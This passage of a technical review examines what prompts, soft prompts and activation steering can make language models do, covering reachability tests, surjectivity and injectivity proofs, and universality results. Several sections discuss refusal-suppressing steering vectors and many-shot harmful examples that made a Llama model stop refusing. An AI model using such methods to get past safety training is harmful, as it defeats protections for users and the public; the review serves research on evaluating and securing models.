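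Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved, and even the best model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had a median of 0.718. When users asked this model for harder text without mentioning formality, it also made the text more formal. It did worse on requests that went against this association, such as requests for harder but less formal text.

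Chang and colleagues then had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write several versions for each request and kept the one closest to the target. With four versions, its median total error was 0.404, lower than any tested model achieved in one attempt. The model could therefore produce better outputs without any change to its weights, but it rarely did. Finding them also took a lot of computation, since each doubling of the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.031.

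### What "unreachable" means in a sampled test

The sampled tests have a similar limitation. In the main formality experiment, the models used greedy decoding and the feedback followed a fixed template, so only the requested number varied for a given opening. Cheng and colleagues report verifying that the requested formality values "are reachable with some input", and they checked the extremes, 0 and 1, by hand. A differently worded request might therefore produce a score outside the estimated reachable set. They acknowledge that their guarantees do not transfer to other inputs, starting texts or measures of formality.

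The threshold *p* also limits which outputs the test can find. If an output appears in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 104 conversations will miss it about 99% of the time. To find such outputs reliably, the tester would have to lower *p* to 0.0001 and run about 53,000 conversations.

Low controllability in these tests is therefore compatible with the high reachability that Bhargava and colleagues found for single tokens. They needed to find only one working prompt per target, often one that would almost never turn up in a random sample of ordinary requests. If a random sample misses a target, we can conclude with the stated confidence only that the target is uncommon under the chosen inputs. The percentages are also not comparable, because choosing one token is a different task from setting the formality of a whole reply.

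Some methods combine search with a fixed input distribution. In importance sampling, the tester searches for inputs that trigger a rare output, then weights each by its likelihood under the original distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* reports that on small transformers, importance sampling worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and that both beat plain sampling. But according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the search often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets, and the estimated probability then falls to zero.

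### From a test to a certificate

*Controllable AI* places reachability in a wider framework that treats a language model as four nested processes: attention across tokens, the pass through the layers, text generation and interaction with the user. Each step of an outer process requires a complete run of the processes inside it. A controller can in principle act on any of the four, for instance by steering activations between layers. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider interaction the hardest to control because the user can only enter text and read the replies.

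They propose that regulators use sampled reachability tests as certificates, alongside benchmarks. Some of their claims go beyond what the mathematics supports. They say that "no admissible sequence of interventions" can produce the formality levels outside Gemma3-4B's controllable set. But a level is excluded from that set if too few starting texts reach it, so it may still be reachable from many of them. The test also tried only one template.

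They also write that such a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". The bound is distribution-free in the statistical sense that it holds for any distribution of outputs. The tester still has to choose the inputs, and other inputs can give a different reachable set.

This matters most when the target is harmful behavior. To keep the number of samples manageable, Cheng and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe. With δ and *p* at 0.05, the formula gives a sample size of 72 conversations. If none of them contained an unsafe reply, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that unsafe replies occur in fewer than 5% of conversations of that kind. This would be a weak assurance for a service with millions of users, and it would not apply to someone who searches for a prompt that breaks the model. Cheng and colleagues mention adversarial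 inputs as a future use of their method. A tester could sample from a collection of known attacks, and the guarantee would cover attacks drawn from that collection.

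## Which internal states text can produce

Sampled tests can't rule out rare outputs, but researchers have proved results about internal states (the activations at a given layer and position) that cover every possible prompt. Activation steering can make a model comply with requests it normally refuses, and some safety researchers take this as a sign that a prompt could do the same. The proofs bear on whether that follows, because it depends partly on which internal states text can produce.

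### Injective and surjective functions

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. It is surjective if every value in the target set is the output for some input. Suppose a toy model accepts only three prompts, A, B and C, and its activation can take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. If A gives 1, B gives 2 and C gives 4, the function is injective, but it is not surjective because no prompt gives 3. If the only possible values were 1 and 2, and A gave 1 while B and C both gave 2, the function would be surjective but not injective.

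In a real model, an activation is a vector of real numbers, and the possible vectors form a continuous space. Texts are countable, meaning they could all be put in one numbered list, shortest first. No such list can include every point of a continuous space, so the function from text to activations cannot be surjective, whatever the weights are. This obstacle disappears when the input is learned vectors instead of text, because they are also points of a continuous space.

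### Reaching any final state with input vectors

For input vectors, the function is in fact surjective in most current transformers, as Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved. Their result relies on pre-layer normalization, a common design in which each part of a layer rescales its input to a standard size, computes something from the rescaled vector, and adds the result to the original vector:

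g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Here LN is the rescaling and *f* is the attention step or the small network. Since LN(x) has a limited size and *f* is continuous, the added term f(LN(x)) is never longer than some number *M*. To reach a target *y*, we need an *x* that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is a continuous function of *x* that always lies within *M* of *y*, so it maps the ball of radius *M* around *y* into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one point of that ball unchanged, and that point is the required input.

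The idea is easier to see with single numbers. If the added term always lies between −5 and 5, then x plus this term is below 100 when x is 94 and above 100 when x is 106. The sum changes continuously with x, so it must equal 100 for some x between 94 and 106.

A stack of surjective layers is also surjective, so Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that transformers of this design are surjective for all weights except a set with zero volume. In principle, every sequence of final-layer activations therefore has some sequence of input vectors that produces it.

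The proof requires only that *f* be continuous, so it applies to a network with random weights as well as to a trained model. Attention without the normalization and the added original vector is not almost always surjective. The property comes from how the layers are connected and is not evidence of what a model has learned. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is also surjective.

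They also tested the result on GPT-2. Their targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. The program optimized one input vector for each position so that the final activation there decoded to the desired token. It succeeded for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token. This setup is generous because the input contained one freely chosen vector for every output token.

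### Why this does not carry over to typed text

Jiang and Haghtalab write that, at least in theory, safety training cannot prevent these architectures from producing harmful outputs. They note that the theorems hold in embedding space and assume direct control over the input vectors, which a typed prompt does not give. They also note that the theorems don't guarantee that anyone can find the right input efficiently.

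Surjectivity also fails once the model continues from its own output. Jiang and Haghtalab show that, for any given model, the final activation at a position is always within a fixed distance *C* of the input vector at that position. When the model takes its first output vector as its next input, the second output vector must therefore lie within *C* of the first, so no input produces a pair of vectors that are further apart.

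The same bound limits soft prompts, although Jiang and Haghtalab do not discuss this case. If the user's text is fixed and only the vectors before it vary, the final activation at the last word stays within *C* of that word's input vector. Reaching every final state at a position therefore requires control of the input at that position.

### Every prompt has its own state

Text can't produce every internal state, but different texts almost surely produce different ones. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the second claim for the activation at the last token, which determines the next prediction.

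Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For instance, x² − 1 is zero at only two points on the number line. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have probability zero of giving the prompts the same activations. This remains true after gradient descent, because its steps almost surely do not map a region with volume to a set without any. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, had already proved a similar result, but only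 for models with random initial weights.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two identical. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced no collisions either.

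Injectivity makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. The activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries tokens at the first position until one gives the observed activation, keeps that token, and repeats this at each later position. Nikolaou and colleagues used it to recover 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's activations without error.

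This shows that the activations contain the full text, but a model may make little use of that information. Injectivity also holds only for real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible when the input can be any vector.

### Steered states match no prompt exactly

Mishra and colleagues built on the injectivity result to prove that the activations of a steered model almost surely never arise from any other prompt without steering.

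The argument is simplest at the first position. If the operator steers the model on one prompt and runs it normally on another, the activations match only if the steering vector exactly equals the difference between the two unsteered activations. For any given pair of prompts, a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling that difference. There are only countably many pairs of texts, and countably many events of probability zero have a combined probability of zero, so the probability of a match for any pair is also zero.

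Later positions are more complicated because the steered activations before them also affect the result. For these, Mishra and colleagues again use a squared distance:

g(Θ, v) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

Here Θ stands for the weights, *v* for the steering vector, r′ for the activation of the unsteered prompt, and *r* for the activation of the steered prompt just before the operator adds *v*. This function is real-analytic and not identically zero, so it is zero only on a set of zero volume.

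In practice, operators usually compute a steering vector by taking the average activation over prompts that show some property and subtracting the average over prompts that don't. Such a vector isn't random, but it is a real-analytic function of the weights, so the argument still works if each group contains at least two prompts and the prompts vary in length and wording. If the groups contain only one prompt each, B with the property and A without it, the vector is B's activation minus A's, and adding it to A's activation gives B's exactly. Even when someone chooses a vector to force a match, the activations almost surely differ again at the next position.

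### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and one persona vector that pushes the model toward the character trait "evil". They tried ten prompts for each vector.

SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time. This was to be expected, because the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. The Llama model therefore has only 128,256 possible activations there, in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

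Mishra and colleagues then picked, at each position, the token whose activation was closest to the steered one. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and the model responded to the reconstructed prompts as it does without steering. They conclude that steering causes shifts that another prompt can't imitate. But the result also shows that distance between activations doesn't reliably predict behavior, since the steered state led to compliance and the text state closest to it led to a refusal.

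SipIt only searches prompts of the same length as the original. To try longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples in front of the request, each with a harmful request and a compliant answer that the steered model had written. They measured how far the activations over the request and the steered answer were from the steered model's activations.

In the Llama model, the distance between its activations and the steered ones was smallest with no examples and grew with the number of examples. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, even though this distance was larger. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

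The behavior resembled steering only loosely. A program counted a reply as compliant if it lacked typical refusal phrases. With 64 examples, the Llama model answered a request for a hacking program by describing a social media program to promote a secure network. The growing distance is also hard to interpret, because any long text before a request changes the activations, and the experiment did not compare the results with those from equally long harmless examples.

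### A missing match says little about behavior

The caption of one of the paper's figures reads "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorem does not support this if "behavior" means what the model writes. Prompts can produce only a countable set of states, and a countable set misses almost every point of a continuous space, so nearly any change to an activation produces a state that no prompt matches. Shifting an activation by a billionth of a unit in a random direction almost surely produces such a state, but the model will almost always write the same text as before.

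On real hardware, the same prompt can produce slightly different activations when the computer processes several inputs as a batch. In most of their tests, Mishra and colleagues therefore accepted a token if its activation was about ten times closer to the target than that of the next best token, instead of requiring a distance of zero.

Since many activations lead to the same next token, a prompt can produce the same behavior as steering without producing the exact steered state. Suppose prompts can produce only whole-number states, and the model refuses below 2.2 and complies above it. Steering from 2 to 2.4 makes the model comply. No prompt can produce 2.4, but one that produces 3 also makes the model comply.

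Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to steered states, and counting alone doesn't settle it. Dividing each of the Llama model's 2,048 dimensions in half gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ cells, or about 10⁶¹⁶. There are more possible 121-token prompts than cells, but the weights determine whether the prompts' activations spread across the cells or crowd into a few.

### The same conduct from different states

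In a smaller experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed that the same text can come from different internal states. They put a steered answer into the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations over those words differed from the steered ones. Because the prompt contained the whole answer, the copy is not evidence that a prompt without the answer could have produced it.

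Different steering vectors may also have similar effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain this with a linear approximation. If the output depended only on the sum of two activation values, for example, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second would not change it. They derived steering vectors for five traits by two methods, in models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For sentiment in the larger model, the two vectors were about 123 degrees apart, but an automatic classifier gave the resulting texts average scores that differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is modest evidence, because two vectors would also get similar scores if neither had much effect.

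Prompts and steering seem to affect a model's activations differently. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared activations over the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They also trained a form of steering that sets its strength separately for each token, and it outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks.

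Some of these steering models learned to imitate the activations the prompt produced, and others learned only to make the prompted reply more likely. For some traits the second kind worked better, even though its training did nothing to keep its activations close to the prompted ones. Matching the activations closely is therefore not always the best way to match the behavior.

These findings also weaken one argument that Mishra and colleagues base on the experiment with examples, against the view that steering and examples are two ways of shifting a model's beliefs. Two methods could shift the same belief through different activations.

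### What follows for prompts

Producing a behavior by steering shows that the layers after the intervention can turn some internal state into that behavior, but not that any text can produce such a state. Mishra and colleagues are right that researchers should not count a steering result as a prompt vulnerability, and they recommend that benchmarks report the two separately.

The theorem does not assure a developer that prompts cannot elicit harmful behavior. It would also hold for a model that complied with any harmful request that was politely worded. Only a search over prompts, judged by what the model writes, can provide evidence about this. Mishra and colleagues ran only small searches. An automatic prompt optimizer produced an instruction that included the opening of the steered answer, but the model still refused. Up to 15 learned soft tokens also failed to reproduce a steered answer,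 although the theorem does not cover soft prompts.

For a model with public weights, the distinction matters less, because anyone who can run the model can also steer it.

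## Whether one fixed transformer can be prompted to compute any function

A prompt makes the model compute a function, such as reversing any word, only if that same prompt works for every input. It can't list all the answers, because there is no limit to how many different words might follow it.

Researchers have proved that a fixed transformer can be prompted to compute every function in some very large classes. Each proof begins by constructing a transformer for the purpose, so these universality results don't show that the right prompt could make an existing language model do any task.

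### Giving every function a number

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) considers functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another of the same length. The functions must be Lipschitz with a constant *L*, meaning the output never changes by more than *L* times the change in the input. For any permitted error ε, the paper constructs a single transformer that can approximate every such function to within ε, using a different soft prompt for each function. The error is averaged over all inputs, so the approximation can still be poor for a small share of them.

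The construction relies on rounding. In the simplest case, the input and output are single numbers between 0 and 1, both rounded down to a multiple of 0.1. This leaves ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs, so there are 10¹⁰ possible functions. Wang and colleagues give each function its own prompt. The transformer's weights encode all of these functions, so the transformer can look up the right output for any prompt and input.

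Each catalog number for 10¹⁰ functions has ten digits, as many as a list of the function's ten answers. For sequences of two numbers, there are 100 inputs and 10²⁰⁰ functions. A smaller ε requires finer rounding and a new, deeper transformer.

### Storing sample values in a prefix

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, object that this approach memorizes every possible function and input. Their own construction needs only one attention head, and its inputs are vectors of length one, which are points on a sphere. This is a natural choice because normalization in real transformers also gives vectors a standard length. They prove that the head's matrices can be chosen once for all continuous functions on the sphere. For any such function *f* and any error ε, some long enough prefix then keeps the head's output within ε of *f* at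 every point.

Each prefix position stores one sample of the function. Its key contains a point aₖ, and its value contains f(aₖ). Attention then computes a weighted average of the samples:

output(x) = Σₖ exp(λ x·aₖ) f(aₖ) / Σₖ exp(λ x·aₖ)

The dot product x·aₖ is largest for the samples closest to the input, and a larger λ concentrates the weight on them. Suppose the inputs are compass directions and the function is 10 at north, 20 at east, 30 at south and 20 at west. With these four samples and λ = 5, the head outputs 10.1 for north and 15.0 for northeast. More samples and a larger λ bring the output closer to the function everywhere.

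Petrov and colleagues also calculate a prefix length that is always sufficient. For a sphere of dimension *m*, with *m* at least 8, it grows in proportion to

ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²)

At *m* = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound on prefix length by 2³⁷⁸, or about 6 × 10¹¹³. When a network is trained instead, the number of weights typically grows as ε^−m, so halving the error multiplies it by only 256. The prefix bound may be much too high, and Petrov and colleagues leave open whether prefixes are inherently less efficient than training.

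For functions of a whole sequence of *T* vectors, the construction uses *T* + 2 attention layers. Two of them pack the sequence into a single number, and each of the others computes one output vector from that number. Petrov and colleagues also outline how ordinary tokens could replace the prefix, given a suitable architecture.

### The prompt as a program

In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) require exact answers instead of approximations. They consider every computable function, meaning every function that some Turing machine computes. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, with a fixed list of rules and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine.

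Qiu and colleagues build a transformer that works in a similar way. The prompt describes a machine, the user's input follows, and the transformer generates tokens that record the machine's steps. They prove that there is one transformer of finite size for which every computable function has a prompt that makes the transformer give the correct answer on every input where the function is defined.

A small program in their instruction set shows how this works. It adds one to a positive number written as strokes, so that 11 means two:

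1. Move right.
2. If the cell contains 1, go back to instruction 1.
3. Write 1.
4. Halt.

This prompt takes six tokens plus a start and an end marker. For the input 11, with the head on the first stroke, the transformer generates the record in the left column:

| Generated record | Tape | Head over cell |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 1 0 0 | 1 |
| Move right | 1 1 0 0 | 2 |
| Condition met, go back one | 1 1 0 0 | 2 |
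| Move right | 1 1 0 0 | 3 |
| Condition not met | 1 1 0 0 | 3 |
| Write 1 | 1 1 1 0 | 3 |
| Halt | 1 1 1 0 | 3 |

The tape itself never appears in the text. The transformer reconstructs it from the record by attending to earlier tokens. At the second check, for example, the record contains two moves to the right, so the head must be over the third cell. No earlier step wrote anything there, so the cell counts as 0. The user's input enters the same way, as a made-up record of the steps that would have written it on the tape. (Qiu and colleagues use two cells per input digit, which the example leaves out, to distinguish a written 0 from an empty cell.)

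The same prompt works for two strokes or two thousand, although the record gets longer. Adding "Move right" and "Write 1" before the last instruction gives a program that adds two, and the weights stay the same. The weights therefore act as the universal machine's rules, the prompt as its program, and the generated tokens as its working memory.

Qiu and colleagues rule out some trivial explanations. A finite transformer can't have memorized infinitely many functions, and a finite prompt can't list the answers to infinitely many inputs. The procedures that encode the input and extract the answer run too quickly to compute hard functions on their own. The method is also fairly efficient, since the transformer needs on the order of t·log t tokens for a computation that takes a Turing machine *t* steps.

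### "There is a transformer" and "this transformer"

The theorems differ in what has to be settled before anyone can build the transformer:

| Result | Functions reached | Settled before the transformer | Chosen for each function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Lipschitz functions on sequences, within ε on average | Sequence length, *L* and ε | Soft prompt |
| Petrov and colleagues, one head | Continuous functions on a sphere, within any ε | Dimension of the sphere | Prefix |
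| Petrov and colleagues, *T* + 2 layers | Continuous functions on sequences, within any ε | Dimension and sequence length | Prefix |
| Qiu and colleagues | All computable functions, exactly | Nothing | Hard prompt |

They all have the same logical form:

*There is a transformer such that, for every function in the class, some prompt makes it compute that function.*

A claim about an existing model would have a different form:

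*For this trained transformer and every function in the class, some prompt makes it compute that function.*

The claim about the trained transformer does not follow. A transformer whose weights are all zero gives the same output after every prompt, so prompting can only make it compute a constant function. It can have the same architecture as a universal transformer, so universality depends on the weights. Wang and colleagues themselves describe one-layer transformers that no soft prompt of any length can make fit a particular set of two input-output pairs.

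Petrov and colleagues call their models "pretrained" but explain that the weights are "constructed rather than trained", and they consider such weights unlikely to arise from training on real data. They raise the concern that it may be impossible to prevent a transformer from behaving badly under some prompt, but add that it isn't clear whether this applies to real models. *DeepThink* (2026) describes a follow-up in which the builder likewise fixes the network only after choosing the class of functions, the accuracy and a limit on how many functions it must chain together.

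*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) comes closer to a claim about typical weights. It proves that a transformer with random weights can almost surely imitate every transformer of a given smaller size. But this isn't prompting, because imitating each target requires changing the embedding matrix, which determines how the model represents every input. The construction also needs vectors with more than 12¹² entries, or almost 9 trillion, to imitate a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The proof covers only transformers made entirely of attention layers.

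Even the single transformer that Qiu and colleagues built is an idealization. It uses hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and it needs more numerical precision as the text grows. For a text of *I* tokens, the proof guarantees only a gap on the order of 1/I⁵ between the scores the transformer must distinguish. At a million tokens this is 10⁻³⁰, which takes about 100 bits to represent, while real models often use 16-bit numbers.

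Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that proofs of this kind describe a family of ever larger models, not a single deployed model, whose precision and context window (the amount of text it can process at once) are fixed. What a deployed system can compute then depends heavily on how it handles text that no longer fits in the window. If it replaces old text with a short summary, its memory has a constant size, so it can't check additions of arbitrarily long numbers. If a program instead keeps the full text, feeds it to the model piece by piece and appends each new token at the end, the same model has memory that grows with the input.

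### A trained model as a universal machine

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, studied an existing model, Google's post-trained gemini-1.5-pro-001. They had it imitate a Lag system, a type of computer described in 1963 that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, appends the one or two symbols that the rule specifies, and deletes the first symbol.

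Schuurmans and colleagues translated a known universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, into a Lag system with 2,027 rules. They wrote a system prompt containing all the rules and tested the model on each one. It gave the right answer all 2,027 times. Every computation applies these rules one at a time, so this finite check covers computations of any length.

The argument also requires greedy decoding with fixed random seeds, so that a rule that worked in the test always works. A program outside the model must store the string, send the next two symbols with the system prompt, and append the reply. The string must be able to grow without limit, so 16 of the rules append two symbols instead of one.

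Schuurmans and colleagues describe this loop as a natural extension of ordinary decoding and call the model "unaided". But in each call, the model only has to find a pair of symbols in a list and copy the result. They prove that a 4-gram model, a simple table that predicts each token from the three before it, can do this too, so the result is correct but shows little about what the model learned in training. The method is also far from practical, since with a string of 100 symbols, moving the simulated machine's head one cell to the right takes 980,400 calls to the model.

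The group later repeated the test on a Gemini model, but Google has since withdrawn that model, so outsiders can no longer verify the result. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) therefore repeats the test on an open-weight Llama 4 model, with a smaller system of 1,857 rules. An automatic search, guided by the rules the model still got wrong, found a system prompt that made the model apply all of them correctly.

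They also tested small, untrained networks with random weights. For these, they trained a codebook that assigns a vector to each of the system's 249 symbols, instead of writing a prompt. With vectors of 64 numbers, they found a working codebook for all 30 random initializations of each of three architectures. Such a codebook contains about 16,000 numbers to satisfy 1,857 rules, which makes the result less surprising, but the result still supports their conclusion that universality doesn't come from training. In their view, training adds "programmability", which makes a suitable prompt easier to find.

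Lewandowski and colleagues also write that universality guarantees a prompt for any computable behavior, so a failure to elicit a behavior is in principle a failure of prompting. This is true only if "prompt" includes the program and data on the external string, and "behavior" includes coded output that someone has to decode. A program run on this system could print insults, but they would not be evidence of a latent mode in the model, because they would come from the program and the model would only be matching pairs of symbols.

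### Existence says little about the prompt

A universality proof guarantees that a prompt exists, but it involves no distribution over prompts, so it doesn't show how likely anyone is to write that prompt. It could be one that no user would ever type.

It doesn't guarantee a short prompt either, and most functions can't have one. There are 2^(2²⁰) functions from a 20-bit input to yes or no. At about 17 bits per token, there are far fewer prompts of up to 60,000 tokens than functions, so nearly all of these functions need a longer prompt, whichever transformer one uses.

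The functions people care about can usually be described much more briefly than a random one, but the length of the prompt still depends on the model's weights. "Translate into French" works on a trained model because its weights already encode a great deal of French. The transformer built by Qiu and colleagues can only follow machine instructions, so its prompt for the same task would have to contain an entire translation program, including the dictionary.

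Finding the prompt is a separate problem from proving that it exists. Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025), in *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, note that such guarantees often don't address optimization, and that the prefix result does not imply that anyone could learn the prefix in practice. For a given transformer and task, Yu and colleagues' NP-completeness result makes a fast, general search method unlikely. With a truly universal machine, even checking a candidate prompt can be impossible, because no algorithm can determine for every program and input whether the computation will finish.

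## What a prompt or prefix cannot make a given model do

The universality proofs work because the builder chooses the weights to suit the prompts. The user of an existing model cannot choose its weights, and researchers have proved several limits on what prompts can do once the weights are fixed. One is an exact limit on a single attention layer. Others apply to the whole model but may take effect only at lengths far beyond those in use.

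### Attention within a single layer

In their 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues compared prefixes with weight training, starting from one attention head. The softmax divides the exponentiated score of each content token (a token of the actual text) by the sum over all positions. A prefix of one position adds a term to this sum. It leaves the content tokens' own scores alone, because each score depends only on the two content tokens involved and on the weight matrices. If the prefix receives a share *p* of the attention, the weight of token *j* changes from aⱼ to

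aⱼ′ = (1 − p) · aⱼ

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If a prefix then takes half of the attention, the weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, but the first is still 1.5 times the second, and no prefix can change this ratio.

The head's output changes in an equally simple way:

t′ = p · v + (1 − p) · t

Here *t* is the output without the prefix and *v* is the prefix's value vector. If the two tokens have values of 10 and 20, then *t* is 14, and a prefix with a value of 30 and half of the attention moves the output to 22. The vector *v* is the same for every text and only the share *p* varies, so the prefix acts as a bias that pushes the output toward a fixed point with varying strength. Training the weights can change the scores, so it could make the head attend more to the second token than to the first.

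With a longer prefix, the push is a mixture of several value vectors, and the mixture can depend on the text. But Petrov and colleagues found that with trained prefixes the mixture hardly changed, because attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. They suspect that two requirements on each prefix vector conflict, since its key has to attract attention and its value has to set the direction of the push.

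In the first layer, the same rule applies to soft prompts and ordinary text placed before the content. Whether prompts placed after the content can do more is an open question.

### Tasks the model had and had not learned

Petrov and colleagues then trained small transformers on tasks with short lists of digits, froze them, and trained prefixes for old and new tasks.

| Frozen model | Task for the prefix | Part of the original training? | Accuracy with prefix |
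|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | Sort in descending order | No | 0% |
| 1 layer, 4 heads | Sort up, sort down, add 1, or add 2 | Yes, all four | 90–98% |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | Sort up, then add 1 | Only the two parts | 93% |
| 40 layers, 4 heads | Count copies of each digit | No | 1% |

The one-head model had learned to sort in ascending order with 91% accuracy by attending to the smallest digits first. Descending order requires the opposite attention pattern. Training all the weights produced that pattern and reached 85% accuracy, while the prefix never produced a correct list.

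The four-head model was trained equally often on four tasks, with nothing to indicate which one to do, so without a prefix it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix made it do one task almost always. The activations after the attention layer showed no relation to the task the model was about to do when there was no prefix, but fell into separate clusters when prefixes were added. A fixed shift in the activations was enough to select among computations the model already performed.

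The counting task replaces each number in a list with how many times it appears, so 3, 3, 5 becomes 2, 2, 1. The task is easy enough that a transformer with two layers and two heads can solve it exactly. To check whether the prefix just had too few adjustable numbers, Petrov and colleagues compared it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices that are added to the frozen ones. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with as many adjustable numbers scored 0%.

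The theory explains why the one-layer model failed. For the deeper models, training did not find a working prefix, but that doesn't prove that none exists.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot steer a model toward new adversarial behavior, so successful attacks indicate that post-training only masks undesirable skills. This conclusion goes well beyond their experiments with digits, and they leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models. Their finding that a prefix can combine two familiar skills, sorting and adding, into a new task also complicates the conclusion, because a prompt might likewise combine harmless skills into a harmful behavior that the model never learned directly.

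### Changed attention in deeper layers

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that fixed attention patterns are why prefixes do badly on modern models. They trained a prefix for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and looked at the last layer's attention weights, leaving out the prefix positions and rescaling the rest. The pattern over the real tokens had changed considerably.

Both findings can be true because they concern different layers. The ratio is fixed only if the content vectors entering a layer are the same with and without the prefix. They are the same in the first layer, and Petrov and colleagues confirmed on LLaMA that a prefix there left the relative attention unchanged. The vectors entering the second layer already include the push from the first, so their attention scores can change.

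Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. In the simplest case, the prefix takes the same share *p* at every position of the first layer. Apart from terms that are equal for all *j* and so cancel in the softmax, the score that position *i* gives to token *j* in the second layer becomes

sᵢⱼ′ = (1 − p)² · sᵢⱼ + p(1 − p) · bⱼ

where bⱼ is the score that token *j* would get if the prefix's value vector were the query. Suppose two tokens originally score 2 and 1, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If *p* is 0.5 and the values of *b* are 0 and 6, the new scores are 0.5 and 1.75, and the weights are 0.22 and 0.78. The order has reversed, although nobody changed the second layer's matrices.

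The added term depends on *j* but not on *i*, so in this simplified model a prefix can raise a token's score for all positions at once, but it can't create a new relation between pairs of tokens. Counting copies requires such a relation, because each position has to find the tokens equal to its own. This fits the failure on the counting task. In a real model, the small networks between the attention layers complicate the prefix's effects.

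The measurements by Wang and colleagues are limited. The attention patterns come from one example in each of two datasets, which can show that a change occurs but not how common it is. They also compared activations at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with those of the original model. The similarity, where 1 means identical, was 0.998 after LoRA and 0.824 with a prefix of 32 positions. They treat this similarity as a close approximation of the change in attention, but adding a fixed vector would change the activations even if the relative attention stayed the same.

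They attribute the poor performance to a trade-off. Attention weights add up to one, so any attention the prefix receives is taken from the text. A prefix that is long relative to the text leaves too little attention for the text, while a relatively short one receives too little to have much effect. If all scores were equal, 32 prefix positions would receive half of the attention with a text of 32 tokens, but only 1% with a text of 3,168 tokens.

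In a test with one training example per answer category, LLaMA2-7B-Chat answered 21.3% of questions about dates correctly with a prefix and 67.4% with LoRA. Wang and colleagues then moved the learned part outside the softmax, where it no longer takes attention away from the text, and accuracy rose to 71.2%. This doesn't show that the trade-off caused the prefix's low accuracy, because they also replaced the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix. The new version also isn't an input in the sense used here, since it directly changes the attention output at the positions of the text.

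### How much a prompt can make a model memorize

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of input-output pairs that a single soft prompt can make a transformer reproduce. Unlike the universality proofs, this bound applies to arbitrary weights.

The prompt has *m* vectors, and each of *k* inputs should lead to a chosen output of *n* vectors, to within an error ε. All vectors have *d* numbers and a length of at most *r*. The bound also uses the model's Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how strongly outputs react to changes in the input. Two prompts that differ by less than ε/L are then practically interchangeable, which leaves a finite number of prompts that matter. The share of all possible output combinations that some prompt can reach is at most

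[(3Lr/ε)ᵐ / (r/3ε)ⁿᵏ]ᵈ

This share falls below one, and then shrinks exponentially with each further pair, once *k* exceeds

(m/n) · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

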